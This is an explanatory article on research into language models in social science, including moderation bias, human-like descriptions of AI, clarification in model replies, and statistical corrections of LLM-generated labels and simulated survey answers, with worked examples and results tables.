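People who describe racism they have experienced may also need to repeat what someone said to them. Cinoo Lee's 2024 study with Gligorić examined real posts from a neighbourhood social media platform. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent LLMs, disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. Users also disproportionately flagged these posts for removal, so replacing the software with people wouldn't solve the problem by itself.

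In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw other people's posts suppressed in this way came away with a worse view of the community and their own place in it. When the researchers reworded the guidelines that tell users what belongs on the platform, people across the political spectrum became less likely to silence such posts. Platforms could make the same change cheaply, although people may read guidelines more carefully in a study than they do at home.

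### How people write about machines, and how machines reply

*AnthroScore*, the measure of human-like descriptions, relies on a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks. To score the sentence "The system understands your question," for example, the researchers blank out "the system" and have the model estimate the probability of "he" or "she" in the gap, and the probability of "it". The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so a positive score means that the sentence reads more like one about a person. Across 15 years of research papers, scores rose steadily, and papers about language models had the highest. News headlines scored higher than the papers they reported on. Verbs such as "learn" and "attend" have become technical terms, but a measure based on context could still count them as human-like, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that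 scientists increasingly believe their machines are like people.

Gligorić also studied how chatbots and people differ in checking that they have understood each other. A friend you ask to book a table for Friday may ask whether you mean lunch or dinner. Linguists call this grounding, the work that speakers do to make sure they understand each other. For *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2024), Omar Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues had models write the next turn in existing conversations and compared the results with what people had said. The models asked for clarification and checked understanding less often, and tended to proceed as though everything were already clear. Part of the cause was preference training, which adjusts a model towards the answers that people rate more highly. Training on typical preference data reduced grounding further. A likely reason is that people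 who rate a single reply prefer a full answer over a clarifying question, even when the question would have led to a better answer later.

In 2025, Shaikh, Eric Horvitz and others analysed logs of real conversations for *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* and found that the problem persisted. LLMs were a third as likely as people to start a clarification, and leading models of the time did poorly on a set of requests that called for one.

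## When can conclusions drawn with language models be trusted?

A conclusion drawn from an LLM's labels can be sound if people label a random sample of the same texts and the researcher uses the human labels to correct the result. Confidence-driven inference, the method Gligorić helped develop for this, guards well against false findings. It's less clear how much human work it saves, because human labels alone gave better results on average in a much larger independent test.

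An accurate LLM can still lead to false conclusions, because its mistakes aren't random. Suppose managers and their staff write equally politely, and half of each group's emails are polite. An LLM labels 90% of each group's emails correctly but tends to mistake formality for politeness, so the only emails it mislabels are impolite ones from managers and polite ones from staff. It will then find 60% of the managers' emails polite and 40% of the staff's, a gap of 20 points where none exists. Labelling more emails won't close the gap. Use-mention errors also bias results, by inflating the count of hateful posts wherever people argue against hatred.

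Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) found a real case in which GPT-4o's labels reversed a conclusion. They report it in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, their paper on confidence-driven inference, which appeared at NAACL in 2025. They tested whether headlines with words like "expert" and "proven" are more likely than others to treat global warming as a serious concern. Such headlines are less likely to do so according to the human labels but more likely according to GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on this task than on the other two in the study.

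### Confidence-driven inference

The method has four steps:

1. The LLM labels every text.
2. A second prompt asks the LLM for the probability that its label is right.
3. People label some of the texts. A text has a higher chance of selection if the LLM is likely to have got it wrong. The researchers predict this from the LLM's stated confidence, using a small statistical model that they retrain as human labels come in.
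4. The researchers combine the two sets of labels into one estimate with a confidence interval.

For an average, such as the share of polite emails, the estimate is:

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ ( λĤᵢ + (Hᵢ − λĤᵢ) × ξᵢ/πᵢ )

Here n is the number of texts, and the sum runs over all of them. Ĥᵢ is the LLM's label for text i (1 for polite, 0 for impolite), and Hᵢ is the human label. ξᵢ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the text's chance of getting a human label. The tuning weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on the LLM. Since ξᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, the LLM's labels cancel out on average and the human ones remain, so the estimate is right on average in large samples, however biased the LLM is.

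In an invented example with λ set to 1, an LLM calls 60% of 1,000 emails polite. People label 200 of the emails, drawn at random, so each email has a 0.2 chance of being labeled. They find 16 impolite emails that the LLM called polite, and no polite emails that it called impolite. Dividing 16 by 0.2 gives an estimated 80 mistakes in the full 1,000, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 52%.

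Now suppose the LLM was unsure about 200 of the emails and confident about the other 800. The researchers can still afford about 200 human labels, but they give each unsure email a chance of 0.5 and each confident one a chance of 0.125. People find 28 mistakes among the unsure emails and 3 among the confident ones. Simply dividing 31 by 200 would suggest that the LLM is 15.5 points too high, because the sample has too many difficult emails. Dividing each group's mistakes by its own chance of selection solves this:

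28/0.5 + 3/0.125 = 56 + 24 = 80

The estimate is again 52%, but it is more precise. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, give the expected squared error of this kind of estimate when λ is 1:

(1/n) × ( Var(H) − E(H − Ĥ)² + E((H − Ĥ)²/π) )

Var(H) is the variance of the human labels, and E is an average over all texts. Raising π where mistakes are common shrinks the last term. In the invented example, 200 random human labels alone would give a 95% margin of error of ±6.9 points. Adding the LLM's labels cuts it to ±4.7 points with equal chances of selection and ±4.3 with unequal ones. Unequal chances help more if the mistakes are concentrated in a few recognisable texts, and not at all if the LLM is equally likely to mislabel every text.

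By the same formula, if half the emails are polite and the LLM gets a quarter of all emails wrong, adding its labels to a random human-labelled sample does not make the estimate more precise. A worse LLM would make it less precise. The researchers therefore calculate the λ that minimises the estimated error, and setting λ to 0 means ignoring the LLM. The estimator comes from active inference, a refinement of prediction-powered inference. Gligorić and her co-authors added the use of an LLM's stated confidence to choose which texts people label.

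They tested the method on texts that people had already labelled in full, so they could check each estimate against the right answer. The texts were 5,480 online requests, 2,300 headlines about global warming and 2,000 news articles. The table shows the results with 500 human labels. A gain of 30% means that the method made these 500 labels worth as much as 650 human labels used alone.

| Quantity estimated | Gain with confidence-driven inference | Gain with random selection and λ = 1 | How often GPT-4o's labels alone gave a 90% interval containing the right answer |
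|---|---|---|---|
| Link between hedging and politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Link between "we" or "us" and politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between words like "expert" and concern about warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 64% | 61% | 90% |

The confidence-driven intervals contained the right answer 91–97% of the time. The method needed between 250 and 750 human labels, depending on the task, to match the precision of 1,000. The table doesn't show how much of this reduction came from the confidence scores, because the method in the third column lacked both the scores and the tuning of λ.

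The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The texts must be independent draws from the collection the researcher wants to describe, which fails if, for example, ideas of politeness have changed since the texts were gathered. The researcher must control which texts people label. The human labels must also be correct, although people often disagree about politeness or bias. λ limits the harm from bad LLM labels, but not from misleading confidence scores, which lead people to label the wrong texts. Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate could then be less precise than one from a random human sample. When they added noise to the scores for the headlines, the gain shrank but didn't disappear.

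### The "LLM hacking" challenge

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test for *Large Language Model Hacking*. The title refers to reaching a wrong conclusion, on purpose or by accident, because of the choice of model, prompt or settings. They had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They then checked whether human labels led to the same conclusions.

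The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. Each figure is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and one for those where they didn't. Cheating was easy, because in 94% of the cases with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones probably do better. But a larger model helped only modestly, as going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters cut the error rate of Meta's Llama 3.1 from 37% to 32%.

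Baumann and colleagues also tested ways to reduce these errors, including confidence-driven inference. (They thank Gligorić, Lee and Zrnic for comments on drafts.) When they simply mixed human and LLM labels, they got false positives for 30–38% of the hypotheses with no real difference. Confidence-driven inference reduced this to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But such corrections missed more real effects than the simple mix, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no LLM, the overall error rate was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used an LLM.

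The 60-point figure sounds worse than it is. The simple mix catches more real effects partly because it reports effects so readily, and Baumann and colleagues attribute this trade-off to statistics rather than a failure of the method.

It's harder to explain why human labels alone did better, since tuning λ is supposed to ensure that using an LLM never hurts. Parts of the study's design favoured human labels. The datasets had at most 10,000 texts, and human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, which left little for the LLM to add. The researchers also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which may be the difficult ones where directing human effort helps most. In addition, the guarantee about λ holds only for large samples. With few human labels, researchers have to estimate both λ and the LLM's errors from very little data, and may lose more precision than the LLM adds.

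Gligorić seems to have accepted much of the criticism. In their 2026 paper on p-hacking, Thomas and colleagues cite Baumann's team when they note that these corrections can be too cautious in limited samples and miss true effects. The method's protection against false positives has held up well. The saving of a quarter comes from five estimates on three datasets, so researchers shouldn't count on it elsewhere without a pilot.

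### Simulated survey answers

Some researchers use LLMs to stand in for survey respondents. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether researchers can make the results usable through rectification, which means correcting the model-based estimate with a smaller sample of human answers. Gligorić presented this study to survey producers.

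The team had four small or inexpensive models answer three survey questions as particular respondents. One question asked people in the United States what they had eaten in the past 24 hours. The others asked whether people lived better than their parents had at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices kept their politics out of decisions. Some prompts gave only the respondent's demographic details, and others added a personality sketch based on the person's earlier answers. The researchers also tried fine-tuning, or further training, on survey data. They then corrected each average with 100 real answers.

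Krsteski and colleagues tested four ways of using an LLM, which had average errors of 35–86% before correction and 2.8–5.4% after. They report the errors as 24–86% before and below 5% after, but the 24% comes from a simple baseline without an LLM.

Most of the improvement came from the 100 people's answers. In the best case, the simulated answers increased the effective sample size by 14%, making 100 real answers as informative as 114. The average gain for each approach was only 1–7%. Without tuning λ, adding the simulated answers reduced the effective sample size from 100 to about 57 to 68. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of the available human answers for rectification rather than for fine-tuning.

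In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this form of rectification on a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation, using 74 real respondents for the correction. On a scale from 1 to 4, people had rated the accuracy of false claims at 2.04 on average. Rectification brought the most biased simulation closer to that average, from 1.77 to 2.12, but moved another simulation's nearly perfect estimate further away, from 2.02 to 2.11. The corrected figures are presumably so similar because they mostly reflect the same 74 people. Rectification also corrects only the average, so it doesn't help researchers predict how a particular person would answer.

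### Preregistering for the next model

These corrections don't prevent p-hacking, but the protocol by Thomas, Gligorić and Shah makes it harder. Researchers work out their procedure using current models, then preregister the prompts, settings, statistical tests and a rule for which future models qualify. They run the final analysis on the first qualifying model that a company releases afterwards.

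The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using two tasks with known answers. One was to find AI-written texts among 100 peer reviews from 2020, when presumably none were. The other was to pick the lower-calorie day in each pair from the food diaries, where the second day is right about half the time. The team counted a hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

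When a combination produced a hack on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next model released. It did not in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (72.7%). They also followed their own protocol, preregistering the study on 25 March 2026, six days before xAI released Grok 4.20. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one.

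The hacks in the diary task were weak, however. With 100 pairs, a result needs to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 did. The researchers chose a lower threshold of 53% to detect small shifts, but a model guessing at random would reach it almost a third of the time. Only about a quarter of all usable diary results crossed the threshold, so nearly any combination would probably have failed on the next model. The review results are better evidence that hacks often fail to carry over, though there were only 23 of them.

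Waiting for a newer model wouldn't give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked with at least one combination, so a researcher free to search would have found one. Preregistration commits the researcher to a single attempt. Someone could cheat by preregistering many versions in private, but registries have some safeguards, such as blocking near-duplicates.

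The protocol blocked at least 60% of hacks when the researchers simulated a cheater who picks the most promising combination, and at least half when they considered only one company's models. It didn't make real effects noticeably harder to detect. The typical wait for a new model was about ten days. But the tests covered just two yes-or-no tasks, and the protocol can't correct a bias that successive models share. Researchers would still need human labels to correct that bias.

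### People who don't use chatbots

The correction depends on who provides those labels. Researchers often recruit people through online platforms such as Prolific. Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) surveyed 500 Americans on Prolific for *Attention to Non-Adopters* and found that fewer than 5% had never used a chatbot, while 66% of the general population had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. If chatbot users judge texts differently from other people, a correction based on their labels will move the estimate towards their views rather than the public's. The food photographs in *Biased Bytes* posed a similar problem.

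The gap has since narrowed. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 44% of US adults said in February 2026 that they used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, although the wording of the question had changed. Still, 51% used no chatbot at all. Pew also found that 61% of adults under 30 used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 and over.

Zhou and colleagues focus mainly on how companies and researchers develop LLMs. Developers use chat logs and user ratings to learn what people want, but these come from people who already use the product. To find out what other people want, the team interviewed 23 non-adopters, who rarely or never used chatbots, then surveyed 136 non-adopters and 94 regular users. Non-adopters were over four times as likely as regular users to put physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others.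 Regular users gave more weight to writing, creative work and navigating technology, which researchers already test often.

Many of the interviewees weren't opposed to AI. One had been waiting for a younger sister to explain ChatGPT. Another had spent almost two years trying to find a dentist, partly because the booking websites didn't work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers test whether a chatbot can help with problems like these, and that researchers give more weight to labels from people who rarely use one. On a platform like Prolific, though, extra weight would make the results depend on very few people, since 500 participants would include fewer than 25 who had never used a chatbot. The team also recruited its survey participants on Prolific and held the interviews online, so it probably missed the people who struggle most with computers.
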